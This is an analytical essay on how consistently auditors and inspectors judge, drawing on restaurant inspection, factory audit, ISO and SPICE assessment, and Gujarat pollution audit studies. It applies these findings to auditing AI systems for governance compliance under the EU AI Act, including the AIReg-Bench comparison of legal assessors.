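*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) analysed 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee from 1993 to 2000. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100 on a form with 44 items. Among the 190 inspectors who had done at least 100 inspections, the harshest averaged a score of 69 and the most generous averaged 92. They all worked under the same state rules and had the same initial training, but the state did not regularly retrain them to keep their standards aligned.

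The inspectors' averages are raw, so the 23-point range overstates the differences in strictness if inspectors covered different areas. County averages ran from 75 to 88. If restaurants really were worse in some counties, the inspectors there would have low averages without being stricter. The type of restaurant may matter too. In a partial sample, Indian restaurants averaged 74.8 and Thai restaurants 83.1.

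Jones and colleagues doubt that regional differences in quality explain much of the variation, but they did not follow the same restaurants from one inspector to another. The county averages can't settle the question either, because Tennessee had only about 145 inspectors for its 95 counties, and a small county's average may largely reflect one inspector's strictness.

More consistent scores might not have protected diners. Forty-nine restaurants that caused outbreaks of foodborne disease had averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection, close to the state average of 82.2.

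In Pima County, Arizona, two inspectors covered the same restaurants, according to records that the Arizona Daily Star obtained. In 2015, one inspector made most of the routine visits to a district of about 160 restaurants. More than 85% of the restaurants received "excellent", the highest rating, and the rest received "good". The next year, the inspector split the district with a newly hired colleague, who gave seven ratings of "needs improvement" and failed two restaurants. The original inspector had visited both three times in 2015 and rated them excellent every time.

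The lenient inspector recorded 84 violations in 512 routine visits in 2015, or about one for every six visits. The county average was three violations for every four visits. One of the strictest inspectors recorded violations at more than nine times the lenient inspector's rate.

The county's inspections chief objected that inspectors visit different types of restaurant and that senior staff have different assignments. So the newspaper compared only junior inspectors at one class of restaurant, and still found a nearly fivefold gap between the strictest and one of the most lenient. This comparison did not hold each restaurant constant, as the equation does, and some kitchens may have got worse between the two years. But the new colleague cited violations at close to the county's average rate, so the original inspector's leniency is the more likely explanation.

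Florida's records allow a better test. Jin and Lee studied 426,831 regular inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 inspectors from 2003 to 2010. Inspections found an average of 7.9 violations on a 55-item list. Holding the restaurant and date constant, Jin and Lee estimated that inspectors ranged from reporting 6 fewer violations than a reference inspector to 16 more, apart from a few outliers.

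Despite this wide range, adding the inspector's identity to the equation raised the share of the variation it explained only from 46% to 51%. Some of the remaining 49% must come from real changes in the kitchens, and some from inspectors reacting differently to particular kitchens or on particular days.

The extremes also partly reflect chance. Florida divides its list into critical violations, "risk factors" and non-critical violations. In a further analysis, Jin and Lee could statistically distinguish 166 inspectors from the reference inspector on non-critical violations, but only 22 on critical violations and 8 on risk factors. Inspectors who were strict on critical violations also tended to be strict on risk factors (a correlation of 0.73), but the link with strictness on non-critical violations was weaker (0.44). Strictness was therefore partly a general tendency, but it also depended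 on what each inspector cared about.

### Fresh eyes

In Florida, inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time found 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.4 found by inspectors who had been there before. The count jumped when a new inspector arrived, fell sharply on that inspector's second visit and then changed little until the next new inspector came.

Jin and Lee considered two explanations. Restaurants may learn what their inspector cares about. If the inspector always checks the bathrooms and seldom checks food temperatures, the staff focus on the bathrooms, and a new inspector who checks temperatures finds many violations. Alternatively, inspectors may pay less attention once they know a restaurant. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and Lee describe new inspectors as having "fresher eyes".

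If restaurants adapt to the old inspector's standards, the jump should be larger when the new inspector is stricter than the old one. If inspectors' attention fades, the jump should appear regardless of how strict the old inspector was. The records mostly fit the fading-attention explanation. When a new inspector was 65% stricter than the old one, the difference in strictness added only 1.9% to the critical violations found, added nothing to the risk factors, and slightly reduced the non-critical violations.

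After allowing for differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee found that on a second visit, a new inspector reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than a repeat inspector. From these figures, they attribute about 48% to 67% of the raw 27% gap to attention, and the rest to differences between restaurants, changes over time and differences between inspectors.

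This split is an inference, since nobody recorded where the inspectors looked. Restaurants might still adapt to an inspector's habits within one of the three groups of violations, so Jin and Lee repeated the analysis for each of four common items. New inspectors found more violations on all four, but the effect for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food was only 3.8%, compared with 12.7% for all non-critical violations. Adaptation may therefore explain more of the gap than the split suggests.

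The gap also doesn't seem to come from Florida sending new inspectors to its worst restaurants, since a restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was very slightly less likely to get a new inspector. Jin and Lee also looked at changes of inspector that followed retirements and new hires in the area, which don't depend on the condition of any one restaurant, and found almost the same jump in critical violations. They think bribery is an unlikely cause, because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and a separate branch of the agency set the amount.

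Familiarity could affect a governance audit in the same way. An auditor who returns to the logistics company for a third year may first check the dates of the committee's approvals, because those were a problem last year, and spend little time on where the training data came from.

### The previous site and the end of the day

Ibanez and Toffel studied whether inspectors' schedules affected their inspection results. They used 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey, and compared only visits by the same inspector to the same establishment. On average, inspectors spent about an hour on a visit and recorded 2.4 violations.

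Each violation inspectors cited at one establishment led them to cite 1.5% more at the next. The estimate is about 1.7% in the version published later, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. At that rate, an inspector who has just cited ten violations will cite nearly a fifth more at the next stop than one who has just cited none. After visiting a site that had clearly worsened, with at least two more violations than at its last inspection, inspectors cited about 8% more at the next. Visiting a site that had clearly improved made no difference to how many they cited next.

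The carry-over faded slowly, with each violation at the site before last adding about 1%. The last site of one day also affected the first site of the next almost as much as one site affected another within the same day. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad inspection sours the inspector's mood and makes violations seem more common. Local conditions could also explain the pattern, because inspectors try to group visits by location and a heatwave or pest outbreak could cause violations at neighbouring restaurants.

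Inspectors also found fewer violations as the day went on. At each inspection, they found 3.15% fewer than at the one before it that day. In the published version, Ibanez and Toffel instead measured the time already spent inspecting, and found that violations fell 3.7% for each hour. In the Florida data, the drop was about 3.5% to 4% for each earlier inspection that day.

Inspectors cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. These visits were also about 4% shorter, but inspectors cited violations at about the same rate, which suggests that they cited fewer because they wanted to get home, not simply because they worked less well. They cited fewer non-critical violations, but there was no clear effect on critical ones. Fatigue seems to have affected both kinds, although the evidence is weaker for critical violations.

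The effect of familiarity also appears in these records. Inspectors returning to an establishment cited about 11% fewer violations than on their first visit. They also stayed about 9% longer, so rushing does not explain the drop.

### Factory auditors

Governance audits resemble factory audits more than restaurant inspections. Private auditors, usually working in teams, visit clothing, electronics and toy factories for the brands that buy from them, and check conditions such as working hours, wages, child labour and fire safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory and controlled for how many times auditors had visited it and for who paid, which also affected the results. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

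The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. As far as Short and colleagues could tell from interviews, it did not match particular auditors to particular kinds of factory.

Teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. The effect is smaller than in restaurants, perhaps because the other members could still be new to the factory.

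Teams found more violations when their best-trained member had taken more company courses, on subjects such as labour law or detecting false payroll records. Each additional course was associated with 2% more violations, and a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would find about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. But teams with a member who had a postgraduate degree did not find significantly more violations than teams without one.

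Teams also reported more violations when their longest-serving auditor had been with the company longer, though each extra year added less. According to the published coefficients, a team whose longest-serving auditor had five years' service would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving auditor had one year.

In Florida, by contrast, inspectors in their first 30 inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than more experienced ones. Both results could be right, because new inspectors tend to follow the rules strictly and record everything, while experienced ones use more discretion. But factories may hide child workers or keep false payrolls, and managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that auditors learn on the job how to detect this. Governance auditors probably need to be both thorough like new inspectors and suspicious like experienced ones,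 since a developer can show them tidy minutes and not mention the release log.

All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. The difference between mixed and all-female teams could be due to chance. Short and colleagues offer several possible reasons why teams with women reported more, including that factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to female auditors. They can't tell from their data which reason is correct, and an explanation that depends on interviews with factory workers may not apply to an audit of a software company.

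### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the causes roughly by the size of their effect on the number of violations reported.

| Cause | Effect on violations reported | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest inspector instead of an average one | About 3 times as many | Florida restaurants |
| Inspector's first 30 inspections | 18–27% more | Florida restaurants |
| Most senior auditor has five years' service, not one | About 20% more | Factories |
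| Inspector new to the site | 13–18% more | Florida restaurants |
| Previous site had clearly got worse | 8% more | Restaurants in three states |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more | Factories |
| Visit likely to overrun the working day | 5% fewer | Restaurants in three states |
| One more hour of inspecting earlier that day | 3.7% fewer | Restaurants in three states |
| One more training course | 2% more | Factories |

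The order of these effects depends partly on the units. Four hours of earlier inspections would reduce the count by about 14%, more than the effect of an overrun, and five training courses would increase it by about 10%. The figure for the strictest inspector compares an extreme case with the average, and chance may have exaggerated it. Two ordinary inspectors differ much less.

Overruns are the easiest cause for a manager to remove, because inspectors can be scheduled so that they don't start visits that will probably end after hours. A manager can reduce fatigue by limiting the number of visits in a day, and Ibanez and Toffel's discussions with inspectors suggest that spreading visits more evenly often costs nothing. They estimate that inspectors would report 11% more violations if fatigue and overruns had no effect and the carry-over from previous sites doubled. The doubling is hard to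 imagine in practice, since a manager can't make every visit follow one to a site with worse compliance.

Rotating inspectors would reduce familiarity. Jin and Lee simulated assigning Florida's inspectors at random within each district, which would make more than 80% of visits the inspector's first to that restaurant, up from 27%. Inspectors would report 18% more critical violations and 11% more non-critical ones. They would also travel more, because the agency normally gives them work near home, and managers at factory auditing companies said that an auditor who knows the site works faster and so costs less. Rotation exposes each restaurant to strict and lenient inspectors in turn, which is fairer over several years but doesn't make inspectors agree or any single rating more reliable.

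Differences in strictness are the largest cause of disagreement and the hardest to remove. Florida already required at least 120 hours of training in an inspector's first year and 20 hours in each later year, yet its inspectors still differed widely. A manager who wants inspectors to agree also has to decide how strict they should all be. In another simulation, Jin and Lee made every inspector as strict as the average one, and the number of critical violations reported fell by 8%. Similarly, if a certification body trained its auditors of AI systems to match their current average, their verdicts could become more consistent but miss more nonconformities.

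## ISO certification and the effect of who pays

A company that wants an ISO certificate usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can replace one it finds too strict, which a restaurant can't do with its inspector. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies, which compete for clients. Its best-known standard, ISO 9001, sets requirements for quality management, and the newer ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for AI management. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against 42001.

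ISO audits are the audits most similar to AI governance audits, since in both the auditor judges an organisation's processes against broadly worded clauses. UNIDO's *Good Practices* (2016), a guide from the UN's industrial development agency, contrasts this with product testing, where a laboratory can measure a product's strength and compare it with a tolerance. Management standards require "awareness" among staff or "commitment" from managers, and activities to take place "as appropriate". An auditor of the logistics company might have to decide, with no instrument to measure it, how much training in AI is appropriate for its recruiters.

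### A goal that almost nobody has measured

ISO wants its auditors to agree. Its auditing guideline, ISO 19011, rests on principles such as integrity, independence and reliance on evidence. According to the draft of a new edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), auditors who work separately can reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances only if they follow these principles. The draft does not promise that following them is enough.

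There is very little direct evidence on whether ISO auditors agree. No published study appears to have sent two ISO 9001 auditors separately to the same organisation and reported how often their findings matched. More than a million organisations hold ISO certificates, so there are plenty to study, but certification bodies have little to gain from publishing their auditors' disagreements, and few companies would pay for a second audit just to compare it with the first.

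The best measurements come from a different ISO standard, for software development, and are nearly thirty years old.

### The SPICE trials

In the 1990s, software buyers wanted to know whether a supplier ran its projects well enough to deserve a contract. An international project called SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability Determination) drafted a standard for assessing this, which became ISO/IEC 15504. Unusually, its developers tested the standard while still writing it. They were responding partly to critics who complained that software standards rested on gut feeling and conventional wisdom, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* (El Emam and Jung, 2000).

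A SPICE assessor grades a series of management practices for one process in one project, such as quality assurance. The practices start with doing the work at all and go on to planning it, following a documented standard procedure and measuring the results. In the first version of SPICE, the grades were "not adequate", "partially adequate", "largely adequate" and "fully adequate". A governance auditor does much the same with the logistics company's approval process.

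To measure agreement, researchers divided the assessment team into groups, usually of one person each. The groups attended the same interviews and read the same documents, graded each process without conferring, and then met to settle the final grades. *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) gives two reasons for not holding separate interviews: staff might learn the right answers in the first round and repeat them in the second, and the extra interviews would have made the assessments much more expensive.

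Like vignettes, the trials therefore test how assessors judge evidence but not how they search for it. Two assessors who had worked separately would probably have agreed less.

The most detailed results come from a British aircraft manufacturer with 5,000 employees. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith report on a 1996 assessment of the department that wrote software for its ground rigs, on which engineers test an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. Each of 15 processes had one assessor from outside the company and one from inside it, though not from the project under assessment. The inside assessors had taken a five-day course the week before.

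| Process | Practices graded | Same grade | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining system and software | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Implementing the software design | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Defining the standard process | 18 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Peer reviews | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Integrating and testing the system | 21 | 75% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
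| Integrating and testing software | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | 1 |
| Designing software | 21 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Planning the project | 17 | 88% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Setting software requirements | 21 | 95% | 0.87 | 1 |
| Managing configurations | 18 | 93% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Four other processes | 13–54 each | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The researchers required kappa to be significantly higher than 0.4, and six of the 15 processes failed. Two of the six had kappas above 0.4 but too little data to show that the difference was significant. For example, the assessors agreed on 17 of 18 practices in integrating and testing software, but they gave nearly all the practices the same grade, which makes kappa unstable.

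In the table, agreement on processes that resemble AI governance ranges from perfect to poor. The assessors agreed perfectly on managing quality and on holding joint audits and reviews with customers. They agreed poorly on quality assurance and on how the company defined its standard process. The subject of a requirement therefore doesn't predict well how much assessors will agree on it, at least in one company with eight assessors.

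Differences in strictness explain three of the failures. On maintenance, the inside assessor was the company's chief systems designer, who graded much lower than the outside assessor. The two assessors gave the same grade to only about two of 13 practices. On quality assurance and on defining the process, the same outside assessor was stricter than the inside assessor. The inside assessor on quality assurance defended the higher grades by citing inside information, some of which the staff had not mentioned in the interviews. An AI company's internal auditor might do the same, and an outside auditor would have no way to check that information.

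Neither assessor was consistently stricter on peer reviews or on implementing the design. Their disagreements were pattern noise, so teaching one assessor to be more lenient would not have removed them. El Emam, Briand and Smith suggest that the definitions may have been unclear or the evidence too thin.

They also tested whether four grades were too many, by merging "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not". For implementing the design, the share of matching grades rose from 57% to 88%, so the assessors mostly agreed on whether a practice was good enough, but not on how good it was. For quality assurance, they still disagreed on 28% of practices, and kappa fell. The simpler scale could not remove those disagreements because they were about whether a practice was adequate.

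### Typical agreement, and a second draft

El Emam later combined the results of four such studies, covering 19 projects in seven European organisations. Of the 75 processes assessed, 70 had usable kappas. The median was 0.62, a quarter of the values were 0.44 or lower, and a quarter were above 0.78. On the Landis and Koch scale, the median is "substantial" agreement, but the lowest quarter is "moderate" at best.

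One of the five excluded processes was an outlier in which an assessor showed extreme bias. Excluding it makes sense when describing normal assessments, but a company can't exclude such an assessor's ratings from its own results. In the other four, all the ratings fell into one cell of the table, so kappa could not be calculated.

El Emam used the quartiles to create new labels, calling kappas below 0.45 "poor" and those above 0.78 "excellent". These labels rank an assessment against other assessments but don't show whether it is reliable enough to support a decision. El Emam acknowledges that nobody had a basis, such as the cost of errors, for setting that minimum level of reliability.

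The standard's next draft replaced the long list of practices with a few broader attributes, such as whether managers plan a process and whether it has suitable staff. The grades now described how far the organisation had "achieved" an attribute, rather than how "adequate" a practice was. Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, tested this draft at the French drug company Sanofi, where two outside assessors each graded 40 processes on five attributes. Agreement between them, measured by weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. Merging grades generally did not improve agreement.

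These figures can't fairly be compared with those from the aircraft manufacturer, which look worse. Weighting tends to raise kappa when most disagreements are between neighbouring grades. *Interrater agreement in SPICE based assessments* describes an earlier trial in which agreement between two teams was at least moderate without weights and almost perfect when weighted by the severity of disagreements. The two assessors at Sanofi had also worked together before, so they may have shared habits that another qualified pair would not.

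They also had to fill gaps in the standard. They found its description of how a supplier should deliver software too vague, so they added seven steps, including checking the delivery before installation. They also adjusted their expectations to the organisation. Simon and colleagues give the example of a help desk that serves 2,000 users around the world and needs formal procedures. For 20 users in one building, a project leader who logs requests and meets the users regularly may be enough. Both adjustments are sensible, but another pair could have added different steps or required formal procedures at a different size. AI governance criteria meant to suit both a start-up and a multinational also leave the auditor to decide how much formality each organisation needs.

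An assessor's grades for the attributes combine into a capability level for each process, from 0 to 3 in this trial. A process cannot rise above level 1 unless it is graded "fully" for doing its basic work, however well the company manages it. Changing that one grade from "fully" to "largely" could therefore drop a process from level 3 to level 1. Even so, weighted kappa for the levels was 0.70, near the middle of the range for the attributes.

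### Why assessors disagreed, and what changed

*Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments* (El Emam, Simon and colleagues, 1998) lists three reasons assessors at the same interview may give different grades: they may write down different things, they may be unable to tell neighbouring grades apart, or one may systematically read the scale more strictly. It also cites a study that found large differences between assessors who had only taken a course and those who had done at least one real assessment, but no substantial difference from experience beyond the first assessment.

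El Emam and Jung surveyed the lead assessors of 57 assessments around the world. The assessors mostly found the standard's model useful and easy to apply, but they were unsure whether their ratings were consistent and repeatable. They found the ends of the scale easier to use than the middle, and they worried most about the two highest capability levels, which require a company to measure and continuously improve its processes. Many AI companies' governance would probably fall in the middle of such a scale, with policies but patchy records.

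The researchers' main practical recommendation was that assessors should collect all the evidence before they start grading. *Modelling the reliability of SPICE based assessments* (El Emam, Smith and Fusaro, 1997) reached this conclusion from a statistical model using data from three assessments, without a trial of the new procedure. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, 1997) found generally high agreement on individual management practices, with one exception. Finding such an exception requires measuring agreement on each practice separately, but fixing one practice is easier than rewriting a standard.

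It is hard to say how much the trials improved the standard, because national standards bodies also voted on each draft and asked for changes. Simon and colleagues found that assessors agreed with each other about as much on the new draft as on the old one. Three decades later, assessors evidently still need help to read the criteria in the same way, since the standard's descendant for car software, Automotive SPICE, comes with separate guidelines on interpretation and rating from the German car industry's quality centre (VDA QMC, 2023).

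The trials also covered small projects in an older style of software development, and the assessors had volunteered for research on their own reliability. For AI, the trials are most useful as a model for testing a standard before companies rely on it.

### How ISO auditors reach a judgement

Researchers have studied ISO 9001 auditors mainly by interviewing and watching them. This can reveal why two auditors might disagree, but not how often they do.

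One reason auditors might disagree is that certification bodies give them different instructions. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024), in *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, interviewed managers at three South African certification bodies. The managers had all trained in ISO 19011, but they interpreted some of its clauses differently and wrote different audit procedures. ISO 19011 is only guidance, so each body can choose which parts to adopt. Many auditors are freelancers who work for several bodies, so the same person may follow different procedures from one audit to the next.

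The interviews also suggest that auditors differ in how much they examine. Some certification bodies skip the visit to check a company's information if they already know the company. Some auditors keep to a checklist of ISO 9001's clauses and avoid technical questions, and some apply requirements of their own that aren't in the standard. Only three of the ten accredited bodies that Sepeng and colleagues approached took part, and those three may be more open about these problems than the rest, or may have more of them. The researchers compared procedures and opinions, not verdicts on the same company, so different procedures might still lead to the same certification decision.

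Time limits what any auditor can examine. *Exploring hospital certification processes from the certification body's perspective* describes three ISO 9001 audits that researchers observed before interviewing the auditors. One auditor spent about 22 hours on a whole hospital, while another spent the same time on a single emergency department. The first auditor must have examined much less of each department. The auditors also ranged from a trainee lead auditor to one with more than 20 years' experience. But each audited a different place, so we can't tell whether differences between the audits came from the auditor or the hospital.

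For the doctoral thesis *Quality management system auditing*, Kuceja (2017) recorded five certification audits at small companies and then asked the auditors how they had reached their judgements. The auditors arrived with a detailed idea of what they ought to find, whatever the company did, and showed little interest in its own policies and aims. They looked more at the results of a process than at how it worked. Kuceja concludes that a certificate does not guarantee that a company meets ISO 9001.

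Five audits are too few to estimate how often certificates are wrong, but they suggest that auditors could agree only because they all expect to see the same documents. If auditors instead have different ideas of what a good company looks like, they will disagree even when they interpret the clauses the same way.

### Companies that choose their own judge

The managers whom Sepeng and colleagues interviewed saw a lack of competence as the main obstacle to good audits, but they also raised concerns about money. They described companies that offered business or other inducements in return for certificates, and certification bodies that took on more work than they could do well. Some did not see a conflict of interest in helping a company build its management system and then auditing it. These accounts come from industry insiders, some of whom may have been describing their competitors, and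 they don't show how common these practices are.

An auditor can become lenient without being bribed, because a certification body that refuses certificates may lose clients to one that grants them. A company that expects a refusal can look for a more lenient auditor, while the people who later rely on the certificate have no say in who issues it.

Survey evidence on whether companies want strict auditors is mixed. Monash University's *Selection, experience and satisfaction with ISO 9001 certification body and auditors* reports 596 replies to a questionnaire sent to 5,000 firms in Australia and New Zealand. Most firms sought certification for external reasons, such as a customer's demand, and chose a certifier by its reputation and on advice from other firms. A company that only needs the certificate has little reason to want a demanding audit. But firms with strict auditors tended to report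 greater benefits from certification, so some may value strictness.

This survey can't show that strict audits cause the benefits, because well-run firms may both tolerate strict auditors and benefit more from certification. Only about 12% of the firms replied, and a firm that chose its auditor for leniency would be unlikely to admit it.

Checks on certified firms come closer to testing the verdicts. In three projects covering 14 countries, UNIDO and its partners organised short visits to more than 1,600 firms with ISO 9001 certificates. The firms' performance varied with both the body that had certified them and the accreditation body that had approved the certifier, so certificates from different issuers evidently did not mean the same thing.

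The auditors may not be the only cause of the difference. Weak firms may seek out lenient certifiers, and some certifiers may work in regions or industries where quality management is poor. Visiting only certified firms can also reveal wrongful passes but not wrongful refusals.

Certification records could help to separate these causes, because companies sometimes change certifier, just as restaurants get new inspectors. If certification bodies pooled their records, researchers could see whether the same company receives fewer nonconformities from one body than from another. Unlike Florida's restaurants, however, companies choose who inspects them. A company may change certifier because it expects an easier audit, or because it has just improved and wants a more respected certificate. Either reason would distort the comparison, and only an experiment could remove the company's choice.

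### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists ran such an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order requires many of its polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits several times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Normally, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the usual system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their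 readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is fine dust and soot in the air. Re-checks found that 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which random measurement errors would not produce.

The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem.

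Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the usual system. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the drop. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The average change was modest, but it came from altering the auditors' incentives, without stricter limits on pollution.

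The experiment's figures show that agreement between auditors could have been misleading, although the experiment did not measure it. Suppose two auditors had visited every plant under the usual system, and each had reported violations at 7% of them. Even if they had flagged entirely different plants, they would have agreed on the other 86%. A researcher who compared only their reports would have found them fairly consistent, yet each would have wrongly passed at least 52% of all plants.

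More auditors would not have helped if they all depended on the plants for their next contract. Likewise, if every certification body an AI developer might hire fears losing the developer as a client, their verdicts may agree because they are all too lenient.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment measured the effect of the reform as a whole, because random assignment, central payment and re-checks began together and no group of plants got only one of them. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from each, but it is possible to work out what each could have contributed.

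Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, since an auditor who pleases a plant is no more likely to get its business next year. It also stops plants from looking for the most lenient auditor. But random assignment alone would still let a plant delay or dispute the fee after a bad report.

Central payment closes that route, but in Gujarat it also changed how much auditors were paid. The researchers set the fee high enough to cover proper measurements, while plants under the usual system often paid less than that. Some auditors may have become more accurate simply because they could now afford to take the readings. A certification scheme that paid auditors from a central fund but set fees too low might not produce the same improvement.

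Re-checks could work even if companies still chose and paid their auditors, because an auditor who invents a result risks exposure. Re-checks would deter less if exposure had no consequences. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that the re-checks were taking place and that the regulator was involved.

The bonuses were the only change that began in the second year, so any improvement in the first year must have come from the other changes. A further improvement in the second year would be consistent with an effect of the bonuses, but by then auditors had also had a year to get used to the re-checks, so timing alone isn't enough to attribute it to the bonuses. To separate the effects, researchers would need more groups of plants, such as one with random assignment but no re-checks and another with re-checks but no change in who pays.

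Re-checks and bonuses would also be harder to use in a governance audit. Technical staff in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare two numbers. At the logistics company, a second auditor could confirm the date of a late approval but would have to judge afresh whether the committee had carried out its duties. If the first auditor's pay depended on matching that judgement, the safest strategy would be to guess what a typical colleague would write. Auditors might then agree more without becoming more accurate. A certification body could avoid some of this by tying bonuses only to facts that a re-check can establish, such as whether the auditor opened the release log and copied its dates correctly.

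## Experts and software assessing the same AI system

Researchers have only recently begun to compare how different people judge the same AI system against governance requirements, mostly by giving lawyers documents to read. The requirements usually come from the EU AI Act, which requires developers to assess high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. Software that filters job applications, like the logistics company's, counts as high-risk.

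### 120 invented documents

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) created test cases that both lawyers and language models could assess. Companies seldom publish the technical documentation they prepare under the Act, and paying experts to write examples would have cost too much, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, invent the examples.

The model first described fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as recruitment, exam monitoring and credit scoring. It then devised subtle ways each system could breach one article of the Act. Finally, it wrote the part of the documentation that dealt with that article, in the style a developer might use for an assessor. The researchers' instructions steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. The assessors did not see these instructions.

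Each excerpt concerned one of five articles:

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that continues throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Sound data governance, with data that represent the people and places the system is for |
| 12 | Automatic logs of what the system does |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

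The six assessors were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student, all of whom listed regulation as a specialism. They attended a training session on the Act and were told to study it for another hour. Three of the six read each excerpt. They scored it from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high probability) and gave a written reason, which was meant to take about 20 minutes.

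Krippendorff's alpha for the six assessors was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. Two assessors had biases of −0.917 and +0.600 points, putting them about one and a half points apart on a five-point scale. Excluding them raises alpha to 0.786, which means that disagreement relative to chance falls by about two-fifths. The rest remains among the four more typical assessors. The researchers kept all six in their main analyses because they did not want to exclude people after seeing their scores.

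The scores are also weak evidence of false passes. If 4 and 5 count as favourable, the assessors gave 154 favourable scores out of 360. At most 120 of these were for the 40 excerpts steered towards compliance. So at least 34 of the 240 scores for the other excerpts (14%) were favourable, even though the language model had instructions to write a breach into them. The evidence is weak because the model may sometimes have failed to make the breach visible, and the researchers don't treat its instructions as the right answers.

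### One system scored 1, 5 and 5

The assessors disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15. The standard deviation of the three scores for an excerpt averaged 0.638 points for Article 10 and 0.612 for Article 15. For comparison, the standard deviation is 0.47 for scores of 2, 3 and 3, and 0.82 for scores of 2, 3 and 4.

Under both articles, the assessor must decide how much is enough. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Assessors can more easily agree on whether a log exists. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three types. Their overall agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about requirements where they needed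 expert judgement to identify AI-specific risks.

The assessors disagreed most over one excerpt about Article 9, on risk management. Two gave the system a 5 and the third gave it a 1. Marino and colleagues describe the system as one for credit scoring, but an appendix numbers the eight uses differently, and by that numbering it would be a system for dispatching emergency services.

If a 4 or 5 means a pass, two of these assessors would have passed the system and one would have failed it. A company assigned one of them at random would have had a one in three chance of failing, and two assigned at random would have disagreed two times out of three. Differences in general strictness can't explain this, because the strictest and most lenient assessors were only about 1.5 points apart on average, and these scores are four points apart. Someone must have reacted very differently to this document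 or misread it.

The paper doesn't give the three assessors' reasons, but a summary of their team's comments on Article 9 suggests what they might have argued about. The assessors often complained that developers did not manage risks throughout the system's life, neglected vulnerable people, or left monitoring to the customer. For example, a developer might test its credit-scoring software thoroughly before release and then ask each bank to watch for unfair refusals. One assessor may think the developer was careful and gave its customers a sensible task, while another may think it stopped managing risks at release, which Article 9 forbids.

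Marino and colleagues do print the reasons for another case, a fictional system that predicts road hazards. Its developer had trained it mostly on data from wealthy city centres. Poorer and suburban districts had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the risks there. The developer had measured the problem, partly corrected for it, and warned users about what remained.

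The three assessors gave this system 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10. All three noticed that the data were unrepresentative. The first thought the developer's justifications were unreasonable, and chose a 2 over a 1 only because Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements. The second gave the developer credit for admitting the bias but wanted to know how well the correction had worked. The third credited the thorough description of the data but thought a warning to users was not enough.

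They therefore agreed on the facts but differed on how much credit to give for disclosing a fault without fixing it. With a pass mark of 4, all three would have failed the system, so this disagreement would not have changed the verdict, but it might have changed what the developer did next. One of the three would have required better data, while another might have accepted better evidence about the correction.

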